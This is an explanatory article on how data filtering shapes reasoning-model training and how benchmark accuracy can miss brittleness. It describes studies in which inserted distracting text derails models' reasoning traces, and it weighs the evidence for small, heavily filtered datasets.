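# Data filtering for reasoning benchmarks and the brittle behaviour that accuracy scores miss

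## How reasoning models are trained on filtered data and scored on benchmarks

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Developers choose its training examples from much larger pools, using criteria such as difficulty, length or a correct final answer, a process called data filtering. They judge the selection mostly by the model's accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, usually in mathematics, programming or science.

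Models that score well on benchmarks can still fail when irrelevant text is inserted into their reasoning. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 openly available models on five mathematics benchmarks. AM-Thinking-32B, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had the highest average accuracy, at 82.6%. Qwen3-1.7B, about a twentieth of the size, averaged 59.9%. Li and Goyal then took 200 questions that every model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, inserted a passage about an unrelated question into each model's working, and let it continue. Qwen3-1.7B still reached the right answer 98.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for AM-Thinking-32B.

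One pair of models cannot show what caused the difference, because the two differ in size, maker and training method. The larger one was not trained on a tiny dataset either. *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning it on about 2.84 million examples. Still, anyone choosing between the two by benchmark average would have picked the model whose reasoning goes off course in two cases out of three.

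### From a question to a training example

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In these models, a pair of markers separates the trace from the final reply. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes part of a trace for a problem about finding the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation in $x$. Then it writes "Wait, wait" and starts over from the original equation. Traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

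*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what happens when a developer considers a question like that one for training, based on more than 1,000 controlled experiments. For each option at each step, the researchers built a dataset of 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on it, and compared average scores on eight benchmarks. They define the best dataset as "the one that produces the highest-performing model".

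Filtering starts with choosing where the questions come from. Guha and colleagues compared 21 sources of mathematics questions; the best gave an average of 58.8 on the mathematics benchmarks and the worst 38.6. They kept only one source because mixing in more made the training questions more varied but lowered the scores. For programming questions, the overall average fell from 41.3 with two sources to 36.4 with sixteen.

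Developers next filter the questions themselves. A difficulty filter keeps the hard questions, though developers measure difficulty in different ways. The Qwen team discarded questions that an earlier model could answer without writing out any reasoning (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). For programming, Guha and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of each question. For mathematics, they had a model answer every candidate question and kept those with the longest responses, since length can indicate difficulty. The best filters they tested beat random selection by about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in programming.

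The developer also checks that the question is not already in a benchmark, because this overlap, called contamination, can let a model score well from memory. This is the only filter in the pipeline meant to keep scores accurate, even if it lowers them. Ji and colleagues removed both exact matches and questions close in meaning. The Olmo team at the Allen Institute for AI, in *Olmo 3* (2025), searched its training text for short word sequences that also occur in benchmarks, then measured how far each match extended on either side. The team removed more than 60,000 training examples that overlapped with a single reading-comprehension benchmark. Scores on some benchmarks had clearly been inflated, but the model trained on the cleaned data did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked in full.

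Each question that passes the filters goes to a teacher, an existing reasoning model that writes the traces. Guha and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question. They tried several teachers and chose QwQ-32B because it produced better student models, even though it scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the benchmarks.

The last filters act on the traces. The Qwen team removed those with a wrong final answer, heavy repetition, obvious guessing, or a conclusion that did not match the reasoning before it. Ji and colleagues discarded responses with high perplexity, meaning text to which a model of theirs assigned low probability. Removing these makes the remaining traces cleaner and more alike in style.

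Guha and colleagues found little benefit in filtering answers. With mathematics data, checking answers with a GPT model gave a benchmark average of 40.0, against 41.6 for a random selection of the same size. They again followed the benchmark average and dropped the step, so their final set of 1.2 million examples kept traces that a correctness filter might have removed.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and checkpoints

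The finished example consists of a question $x$ and a target text $y$, made up of the trace and the answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the target text becomes more probable. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the method, give the quantity to minimise. For one example whose target text has $T$ tokens, it comes to

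$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

and training works on the average of this over the whole dataset. Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the example's next token, given the question and all the example's earlier tokens. Those earlier tokens always come from the example and never from the model's own attempt. During SFT, then, the model practises continuing the sort of trace that got through the filters.

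SFT on traces from a teacher model is a form of distillation, and the model trained on them is the student. Qwen3-1.7B is a student of larger Qwen3 models. After training it on the teachers' outputs, the Qwen team had it generate its own responses and moved its token probabilities on that text towards a teacher's. It was therefore also trained to continue its own text, including any mistakes, which may or may not affect how well it recovers from them. The team preferred distillation to the full training process for its small models partly because it gave better benchmark scores with a tenth of the computing time.

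Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a question several times, a program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by RL alone. It rewarded correct answers and a tidy format and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Its algorithm, GRPO, which the Qwen team and Ji and colleagues also used, scores each attempt against the others in its group:

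$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Say a model makes eight attempts, six of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets roughly +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from the comparison. That is a good reason to filter RL questions by difficulty too. Ji and colleagues kept only those that their fine-tuned model solved sometimes but not always, which left 32,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in programming.

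During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tracks their scores. A common benchmark is AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are whole numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL. Ji and colleagues started a second stage of RL when performance levelled off in the first. At an earlier stage of training, the Olmo team merged the parameters of two runs of its 32-billion-parameter model. The merged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher in mathematics than the separate runs, and the team chose to build on it because of gains like these.

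A higher benchmark score after SFT does not guarantee a higher one after RL. Yu and colleagues warn of this, citing several studies in which early SFT checkpoints were better starting points for RL than later ones.

### What pass@1 measures

The usual score is pass@1. Evaluators sample several answers to each question because a model's output involves chance, and it may solve a question on one attempt and miss it on the next. If six of a model's eight traces for a question end in the right answer, its pass@1 on that question is 75%. The benchmark score is the average over all the questions.

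The 1 is there because pass@1 belongs to a family. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues proposed the standard way of estimating it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021): with $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct,

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over questions. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, the formula assumes that the $n$ samples are independent attempts at the same question. With $k=1$ it reduces to $c/n$, the 75% above. With $k=2$ the same eight traces give $1-\tfrac{1}{28}$, or 96.4%, so it matters a good deal which version a developer quotes.

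Ji and colleagues and the Qwen team took 64 samples per AIME question, while Li and Goyal and the Apertus team took eight. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives high run-to-run variance on small benchmarks as the reason for averaging. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Ji and colleagues reported 85.3% for their model on AIME 2024, while Li and Goyal, who tested it with fewer samples and a lower limit on trace length, got 80.4%. On AIME 2025, Ji and colleagues reported the lower score, 74.4% against 77.9%. Gaps of a few points between models are therefore somewhat suspect, but the 65-point gap in recovery between AM-Thinking-32B and Qwen3-1.7B is too large to raise the same doubt.

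Li and Goyal's average weights each of the five benchmarks equally, so the 60 AIME questions determine two fifths of it, though there are 1,507 questions in total. The AIME questions also account for about two thirds of the 22.7-point difference between the two models. The scores are much closer on MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems, at 98.4% and 92.1%.

However the scores are averaged, each sample is marked only on its final answer. For mathematics, a program typically extracts the answer and compares it with the reference. A trace that goes straight to the solution earns the same mark as one that takes a wrong turn and recovers, or one that guesses correctly. The model also writes every token in the trace itself, which Li and Goyal call solo reasoning. A pass@1 score from solo reasoning therefore doesn't measure how the model responds to text that someone else has put into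 its working.

### When other text enters the trace

Li and Goyal use the term "off-trajectory reasoning" for continuing a trace that contains text the model would not have written there itself. In their set-up, the experimenter gives the model a question and the opening of its own trace, which may be empty, followed by a passage from elsewhere, called the steer. The model then writes the rest of the trace and an answer.

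The steer can be a distraction, as in the test above, or correct reasoning meant to help. Scoring works as before, by checking the final answer.

Models often receive outside text while they are reasoning. A coding assistant runs a program and gets the output back partway through its reasoning. A search tool returns a document, which may be irrelevant or wrong. Li and Goyal also consider two less common cases, in which a strong model corrects a weaker one halfway through a derivation, or a person who sees the reasoning becoming unsafe edits it instead of stopping it. Qwen3 has a simple version built in. When a trace reaches a length limit set by the user, the system halts it and inserts a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that time is short and it must answer now. The Qwen team says it never explicitly trained the model to handle this.

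Li and Goyal's distractions are a harsher test than most tool use. They follow the phrase "Wait. Let me think" and read like the model's own change of direction, whereas a search result is usually labelled as one. However, AM-Thinking-32B does not support tool use, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, so its developers had less occasion to notice a problem with either kind of text.

Li and Goyal connect the problem to data filtering. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two mixed datasets of about 8,000 and 8,800 examples, and on two heavily filtered ones, LIMO (a published set of 817 examples) and a set of 600 difficult questions with long traces. They measured recoverability, which is how often a model still answers correctly after a distraction, on questions it can solve alone. Checkpoints from the small datasets could have similar benchmark scores but very different recoverability,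 while checkpoints from the larger datasets varied little. Li and Goyal do not claim that less data always means worse recovery. They conclude that "over-optimizing" benchmarks through filtering "could introduce unwanted biases" that solo tests do not capture. However, the filtered datasets were also about a tenth of the size of the others, so size may explain some or all of the difference.

One defence of filtering is that its efficiency outweighs the harm of a few erratic checkpoints. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to bring out strong reasoning. But Guha and colleagues, who also filtered their data, found that accuracy kept rising as they added more, so the case for efficiency is not settled even on accuracy. On Li and Goyal's more worrying interpretation, choosing data by benchmark score leaves everything the score doesn't measure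 to chance, and the resulting brittleness stays hidden until something disturbs the trace. Some would call this an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the quality people want once they optimise for the measure.

The rival explanation is short training or weak models. A small dataset gives a model fewer updates per pass through the data, and Yu and colleagues describe work in which performance on unfamiliar tasks first fell during SFT and then recovered with more training. They also cite several studies in which weak models struggled to learn from long traces. More passes through the same 800 examples, with the filter unchanged, should make the checkpoints more stable if short training is the cause, but should not help much if the filter is.

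## The case for small, heavily filtered datasets

The argument for small datasets rests on the great deal of mathematics that language models now see in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, point out that Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. They argue that if the knowledge is already there, fine-tuning only has to show the model how to use it, and a few hundred excellent traces can do that.

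They call this the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis. It requires that the model's knowledge of the subject be fairly complete and that the examples work as "cognitive templates" that show how to reason through a hard problem at length. On this view, the difficulty of the target problems does not determine how many examples are needed. Other researchers had already found that about 1,000 chosen examples could turn a pretrained model into a good chat assistant. Ye and colleagues think the same result came later for reasoning because it needed more mathematics in pretraining and models that could write long traces.

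They see reinforcement learning as an expensive search for good traces, which a careful developer could assemble directly. They also don't think they are teaching to the test. They report a gain of 40.5 percentage points across ten varied benchmarks, and take it as evidence against the common view that SFT mostly produces memorisation.

Yu and colleagues describe a study in which ten examples with corrupted content were enough to improve reasoning substantially. This fits the hypothesis that the ability was already present, but it also suggests that the traces need not be excellent. Yu and colleagues also cite studies, based on pass@k, in which SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve at all. If those results hold, fine-tuning sometimes adds ability as well as bringing it out.

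### How LIMO and s1 chose their examples

For the first version of LIMO, published in February 2025, Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of mathematics problems, including past AIME questions. They removed every problem that a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, could solve in a few attempts. They then ran stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, several times on the remaining problems and kept those with a low success rate. From these, they sampled across areas of mathematics and levels of difficulty, avoiding problems that repeated the same ideas.

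Filtering left 817 problems, fewer than one in ten thousand of the original pool. The researchers collected official solutions where these existed and added others. After fine-tuning on these problems and solutions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH.

The name LIMO now refers to two different datasets. The second was released on 30 July 2025, according to the group's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). To build it, Ye and colleagues dropped problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved within four attempts, then kept those that a stronger model solved in one to three of 32 attempts, which left 2,125 questions. They scored the traces for these questions by length and by whether they contained certain keywords, and kept 800 examples.

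After 15 passes through the new version of LIMO, the same base model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 95.6% on MATH-500. The new version is almost the same size as the earlier one, but its examples were selected differently, and the AIME score rose by about two questions out of 30. Li and Goyal used the earlier version when they trained on 817 LIMO examples.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base model on 1,000 examples, chosen from about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and diversity. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the first steps. The team removed about an eighth of the questions for obvious faults, such as inconsistent formatting or references to missing images. It then picked out 384 examples that it considered high quality and exempted them from further filtering. For the rest, it treated longer traces as a sign of harder questions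 and used subject categories to keep the selection varied. More than a third of the final dataset was therefore chosen on the team's own judgement of quality.

Training took about seven GPU-hours, which costs a few tens of dollars. The model scored 50% on AIME 2024, or 57% with budget forcing, which adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise end its trace and so makes it continue.

These scores attracted attention in early 2025 but are now of historical interest. OpenThinker3-7B, which Guha and colleagues trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 69.0% on the same exam with less than a quarter of the parameters.

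Even at the time, the comparisons with larger datasets were less decisive than they looked. In Ye and colleagues' most striking comparison, the same base model scored 6.5% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems. But *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) reports 16.5% for the base model without this fine-tuning. The NuminaMath solutions had made it worse, perhaps because they are conventional worked answers and not long reasoning traces. A fairer comparison is with OpenThoughts-114k, about 114,000 examples with traces from a reasoning model, which gave 50.2%.

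For s1, Dohmatob and colleagues list AIME scores of 56.7% with the 1,000 chosen examples and 53.3% with all 59,000, or 17 and 16 correct answers out of 30. The 56.7% also matches the s1 result with budget forcing. Without budget forcing, the model trained on 1,000 examples got 15 right. This is decent evidence that a small selection can come close to the full pool on AIME, but poor evidence that it does better.

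### When a subset beats the full data

Dohmatob and colleagues wanted to know when discarding data can reduce a model's errors at all. They studied a much simpler task than reasoning, which is sorting points into two classes. Each point $x$ has $d$ coordinates drawn from a normal distribution. Its correct label depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls, and a vector $w_*$ sets the direction of that boundary:

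$$y=\mathrm{sign}(x^\top w_*).$$

The learner never sees these correct labels. A generator labels the training points using its own boundary, $w_g$, which may be tilted away from the true one. An imperfect selector, with a third boundary $w_o$, decides which points to keep. The quality of the generator is the cosine $\rho$ of the angle between $w_g$ and $w_*$, and its error rate is

$$E(w_g)=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\rho.$$

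The error is the angle divided by 180 degrees, so a generator whose boundary is tilted by 18 degrees mislabels 10% of the points. The selector's error follows the same formula, using the angle between $w_o$ and $w_*$.

A point is hard for the selector if it lies close to the selector's boundary. A "keep hard" rule retains points with $|x^\top w_o|\le\alpha$, and a "keep easy" rule retains those with $|x^\top w_o|\ge\alpha$, so the threshold $\alpha$ controls how much data is kept. In the version modelled on LIMO and s1, the selector also discards any point whose label differs from its own prediction, which corresponds to checking the final answer of a trace. The learner then fits a linear classifier to the remaining points.

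Dohmatob and colleagues derived an exact formula for the classifier's error when the number of points and the number of coordinates both grow large in a fixed ratio. They proved that when data is plentiful and the selector is nearly perfect, the best rule depends on the generator. For a given amount of retained data, keeping the hard points gives the lowest error if the generator is also nearly perfect, while keeping the easy points is best if the generator is poor. Intuitively, points near the boundary give the most information about its position, but they are also the points that a tilted generator gets wrong.

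That result concerns which points to keep once the developer has decided how many. To examine whether to discard any at all, Dohmatob and colleagues compared four cases, combining little or much data with a weak or strong generator. Keeping all the data gave the lowest error in three cases. A small, hard subset gave the lowest error only when data was abundant and the generator was strong.

They found a similar pattern with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained an image classifier, used it to label images, and then trained a second classifier on a selection of those images. Keeping the easy examples worked better when the first classifier had been trained on only 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. They made more passes through the smaller datasets so that every run had the same number of training steps.

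The link to language models is less direct. Dohmatob and colleagues treat the base model as the generator and suppose that it is strong on most AIME questions but weak on the hardest. That would explain why 1,000 examples are enough to do well on the whole exam, while scores on the hardest questions improve with more data. On those questions, models trained on 1,000, 10,000 and a million examples scored 28.4%, 52.1% and 64.9%. But a model trained on 114,000 examples scored only 47.9%, so something other than size also affected the results.

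They never measured $\rho$ for a language model, but inferred it from the same scores that it was supposed to explain. The base model also did not write the traces in these datasets; as they acknowledge in discussing earlier work, a larger model such as DeepSeek-R1 did. The theory is most useful as a warning that hard examples may help only a model that is already competent.

In this theory, test error is the share of new points that the classifier gets wrong, and it depends only on the angle between the learned boundary and the true one. With three or more coordinates, a boundary can be tilted by 18 degrees in infinitely many directions, and every one of those classifiers has an error of 10%. But they make their mistakes on different points, so they could behave quite differently if the mix of points changed. The model also has no reasoning trace, so nothing in it corresponds to inserting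 a distraction halfway through one.

### Larger datasets and random selection

Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, on s1.1 (a later version of the s1 data) and on their own larger dataset, OpenThoughts3. Across the dataset sizes they tried, models trained on OpenThoughts3 scored higher on AIME 2025, a programming benchmark and graduate-level science questions.

A supporter of LIMO could reasonably reply that Ye and colleagues made their dataset for a model with 32 billion parameters, and that a model with 7 billion may not know enough mathematics to meet their first condition. The supporter could also point out that LIMO contains no programming or science. But unless someone can say in advance how much knowledge is enough, supporters can blame any failure of a small dataset on the model.

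Guha and colleagues found that filtering questions did help, and that the choice of filter made a large difference. In mathematics, keeping the questions to which GPT-4.1-mini gave the longest responses led to an overall benchmark average of 41.9. The same rule with the weaker GPT-4.1-nano gave 39.4. A simple text classifier, trained to prefer questions resembling those in a good source, gave 35.6.

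To compare filters for reasoning traces, researchers generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and sampled 31,600 of those that remained. For mathematics data, no filter beat a random sample. Discarding answers with long paragraphs was especially harmful, but a mathematics test alone would not have shown it. The programming score fell from 14.9 to 5.7, while the mathematics score barely moved, from 64.8 to 64.5.

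They also kept four benchmarks out of the selection process until the end, to check that they had not overfitted the dataset to the other eight. OpenThinker3-7B did well on three of the four. On the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 10.2%, slightly below the 12.7% of the model they started from.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* provides a cleaner test of selection because only the choice of examples changed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and gave each trace a structure score, weighted 40% on signs of backtracking, 25% on signs of checking, 25% on the share of continuous prose and 10% on length. This score resembles the keyword-and-length score in the second version of LIMO. Before training, they recorded a prediction that the 15,607 highest-scoring traces would beat the same number chosen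 at random by more than 2 points.

| Training rows | How they were chosen | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 62,562 | All of them | 69.5 |
| 15,607 | Highest structure score | 69.5 |
| 15,607 | At random | 69.0 |

The selected traces had an average structure score of 0.836, against 0.587 for the random ones, but selecting them made almost no difference to accuracy. Using four times as much data also made little difference, so the experiment doesn't support the view that bigger datasets are always better.

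It cannot rule out a modest benefit, however. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting values of the parameters being trained and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 4.4 points. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, they calculate that each dataset needs about

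$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

training runs. For the 2-point advantage they had predicted, that comes to roughly 100 runs per dataset. They had one of each. The same objection applies to many of the small gains that other groups attribute to their filters.

Other comparisons published in 2026 are more favourable to selection. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, chose 1,000 examples from a set of 23,493 medical questions with traces. They added random noise to a model's parameters until it assigned much lower probability to the first 100 tokens of the traces. The probability fell most for traces of hard questions, so they dropped the group for which it fell least. They then grouped the remaining traces by similarity, using the first 1,000 tokens, and sampled from every group.

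A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the selection averaged 57.69% on ten medical benchmarks. The average fell to 54.09% when Jin and colleagues removed all four parts of their method in turn, leaving little more than random selection. The full method beat the next-best one by only 1.1 points with Qwen and 1.7 with a Llama model. One older method came second with Llama but barely beat random selection with Qwen, so a filter that works for one model may help another very little.

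The same group (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a bolder claim in a later paper, *From Weeks to Hours*, in which they selected questions before generating full traces for them. In mathematics, 5,000 of their examples matched the 89,000 in an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, and 7,500 beat it by 2.5 points. But they used QwQ-32B as the teacher, while the older dataset's traces came from DeepSeek-R1. Guha and colleagues had found that switching from DeepSeek-R1 to QwQ-32B alone raised mathematics scores by 2.6 points, so the better teacher could account for most of that margin.

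The saving in data is harder to explain away. In medicine, Jin and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples they had selected and came within 0.6 points of the score from training on all 23,000 or so. That closed 76% of the gap between a random 1,000 and the full set, which implies that even the random sample trailed the full set by only about 2.5 points.

*LIMR*, from GAIR-NLP, the group behind LIMO, reports a similar result for RL. A selected subset with less than a sixth of a mathematics dataset's questions matched the full set on AIME 2024 and clearly beat a random subset of the same size.

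In most of these experiments, the "random" samples came from data that had already been filtered. Easy questions and traces with wrong answers had been removed from the medical dataset before anyone sampled from it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had rejected newly generated traces whose answers were wrong, and Guha and colleagues tested their answer filters on questions that they had already selected. The comparisons therefore measure what an extra filter adds to fairly clean data. They provide little evidence of how a model would behave if it were trained on unfiltered data.

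Yu and colleagues also warn that many conclusions about training data rest on correlations. Choosing longer traces, for instance, can change the difficulty of the questions, the structure of the reasoning and the total amount of text all at once. If accuracy improves, researchers may not know which change was responsible.

These studies evaluate every filter by accuracy, almost always with the model reasoning alone. Budget forcing is a partial exception because it inserts the word "Wait" into the model's trace, but that word contains no mistaken idea for the model to recover from. Li and Goyal included a model trained on LIMO in their recovery tests, but recovery was not a criterion for choosing LIMO's data.

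Kirouane and Petrocheilos show that a model's reasoning traces can change greatly while its accuracy stays the same. On one set of 1,000 questions, a base model and a model fine-tuned on Greek traces both got 72.9% right, but the median trace was 1,010 words long for the base model and 150 for the fine-tuned one. When they compared training on selected traces with training on random ones, though, they looked only at accuracy. The selected traces contained far more of the backtracking and checking that a model might need after a distraction, but a half-point difference in accuracy cannot show whether the model learned to use these steps to recover from one.

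## The case that high scores hide brittle behaviour

Li and Goyal use a recoverability test to measure how a model copes with distracting, irrelevant text, which accuracy alone cannot show. In their guidability test, they give a model the first part of a better model's reasoning on a question that the first model rarely or never solves. A model that reasons well should ignore the irrelevant text and build on the useful reasoning.

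Both tests are forms of off-trajectory reasoning. If $q$ is the question, $u$ the opening of the model's own trace and $s$ the steer, the model $M$ produces a continuation $v$ and an answer $a$:

$$(v, a) \sim M(\,\cdot \mid q,\,[u, s]).$$

The symbol $\sim$ means the model samples its continuation, with probabilities that depend on everything to the right of the bar. The square brackets join the two pieces of text into a single trace, with no label marking where the model's own writing ends.

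### Recovering from a distraction

For the recoverability test, Li and Goyal use only questions that the model can answer by itself, so that a failure points to the distraction and not to weak mathematics. They also need a distraction that is sure to mislead. Instead of writing one by hand, they have the same model answer a different question and take the beginning of that trace. If the model simply carries on from there, it will answer the other question, so nobody has to judge whether the text is misleading enough. (Distractions taken from other models gave similar results.)

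By default, the steer is the first 20% of the other trace. This leaves the model enough of its 32,000-token limit to return to the original question. The steer goes in either at the start of the model's original trace or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of it, always at the end of a sentence.

One of their examples begins with the equation $x=\sqrt{11-2x}+4$. Without interruption, the model substitutes $y=x-4$ and squares both sides, which gives $y^2=3-2y$. The solutions are 1 and −3, but $y$ equals a square root and cannot be negative, so $y=1$ and $x=5$. In the interrupted version, the model has only begun on the equation when the steer changes the subject to the maximum age of a sample that carbon-14 can date. The model continues with the new problem. It checks its calculation, using a half-life of 5,730 years, and then answers that the maximum age is 350 years. Self-checking, which some developers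 look for when they select traces, doesn't guarantee that a model will notice it is working on the wrong question.

Li and Goyal run the test on two sets of questions. The shared set contains the 200 questions that every model always solved, so almost any drop in accuracy comes from the distraction. The individual sets differ from model to model and are weighted towards questions that the model solves less reliably. Scores on these are lower and harder to interpret, because a model may fail such a question without any distraction. The partial trace can also help the model, since it comes from a successful attempt. Qwen3-1.7B was right 40.9% of the time after a distraction on questions it had solved only once in eight attempts.

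On the shared set, the 15 models recovered 74.9% of the time on average in mathematics. Li and Goyal tested all of them except LIMO-32B in programming, where the average was 59.1%. Most models beat the mathematics average, with a median of 81.4%, but two did far worse than the rest: LIMO-32B, fine-tuned on the 817 LIMO examples, at 29.3%, and AM-Thinking-32B at 33.4%.

| Model | Mathematics score | Mathematics recovery | Programming score | Programming recovery |
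|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 53.3 | 40.6 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8 | 88.0 | 59.8 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 74.7 | 77.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | – | – |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 89.7 | 40.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 90.5 | 47.9 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 89.7 | 43.0 |

The case that high scores hide brittle behaviour is clearest among the best models. The top five in mathematics score between 79.1% and 82.6%, close enough for a developer to treat them as equals, but their recoverability ranges from 33.4% to 87.8%. In programming, the top six score within about three points of each other, but their recoverability ranges from 40.7% to 67.6%.

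Recovery also depends on when the distraction comes. Averaged over the 15 models, recovery in mathematics was 56% when the distraction came at the very start, 77% when it came a fifth of the way through, and about 80% at the later points. R1-Qwen-32B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, recovered from 21.0% of distractions at the start and 88.5% of those near the end, a difference hidden by its overall figure of 69.8%. Li and Goyal suggest that models usually restate the question in their opening lines and need this restatement to recover.

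### Using another model's reasoning

For the guidability test, Li and Goyal select questions that a model solved at most once in eight attempts. Before the model writes anything, they give it the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a correct trace by a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B). They leave out the model's own partial trace because it might already contain the mistake that keeps the model from the answer.

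In one example, a model has to work out how far apart the images of two astronomical objects will be in a telescope. By itself, it answers 23.3 microns. After reading the start of a guide's trace, it multiplies the focal length by the angle in arcseconds, divides by 206,265 (the number of arcseconds in a radian) and gets the correct answer, 48.5 microns.

Such successes were rare in mathematics. The five best models were excluded because they had failed too few questions, which left ten. No model scored above 9.2% on the shared set, which contained questions that were this hard for all ten. The average across the individual sets was higher, at 26.7%, because weak models also fail questions that are not especially difficult.

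Even these scores overstate how well the models build on the help. A guide's trace may contain the answer before it is cut off, in which case the model only has to accept it. Li and Goyal found that 18.6% of the steers in the individual mathematics sets contained the correct answer, and the share rose with the length of the steer. When R1-Qwen-1.5B was given 80% of a guide's trace, 46.2% of the steers contained the answer, but the model got only 43.0% of the questions right, fewer than if it had copied the answer whenever the steer contained it.

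Subtracting 18.6 from 26.7 leaves 8.1 points. The models must have achieved at least this much on steers without the answer, because they sometimes rejected an answer they were given. But some of those successes would have happened without a guide, since a question qualifies even if the model solves it one time in eight. The test therefore doesn't measure how much the guide's reasoning added.

The programming scores look better, at 20.9% to 47.3% on the shared set for the seven models tested. To see how much of this came from the steer alone, Li and Goyal closed the trace right after it, so the model had to answer without further reasoning. They conclude that models "cannot genuinely continue reasoning from the steer". Their figures support this only for R1-Qwen-1.5B and the two models built on it, which scored almost the same with and without further reasoning. The other four scored 7 to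 14 points higher on average when they could continue.

On the shared mathematics questions, the three models with the highest benchmark averages also had the three highest guidability scores, so low guidability is not a particular weakness of high-scoring models. One of the three, LIMO-32B, scored 8.8% on guidability even though it was the worst of all 15 models at recovering from distractions. Poor guidability may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. When the models could already solve a question by themselves, they got it right at least 98% of the time with a guide's text in the trace, so the mere presence of another model's writing does not confuse them.

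The stronger evidence for hidden brittleness therefore comes from the distractions, where the models start with questions they can solve.

### Are stronger models more fragile?

Li and Goyal write in their abstract that "stronger" models on benchmarks are "often more fragile under distraction". Taken literally, this is true. The 15 models form 105 pairs, and in 58 of them, the model with the higher mathematics score recovers less often. In programming, the same holds for 61 of the 90 pairs whose scores differ. But 58 out of 105 is not much more than the half we would expect if scores and recovery were unrelated.

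Spearman's rank correlation takes into account how far apart the two orderings are. Rank the models from lowest to highest by benchmark average, then again by recoverability, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. AM-Thinking-32B ranks fifteenth by mathematics score and second by recovery, so its difference is 13 and it contributes 169 to the sum. The sum over all 15 models is 676, which gives

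$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 676}{15\times 224}\approx -0.21.$$

For the 14 models in programming, the correlation is −0.40. Both correlations are negative, as expected from the headline, but neither is statistically significant. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives the thresholds for a two-sided test at the 5% level as 0.521 for 15 models and 0.538 for 14.

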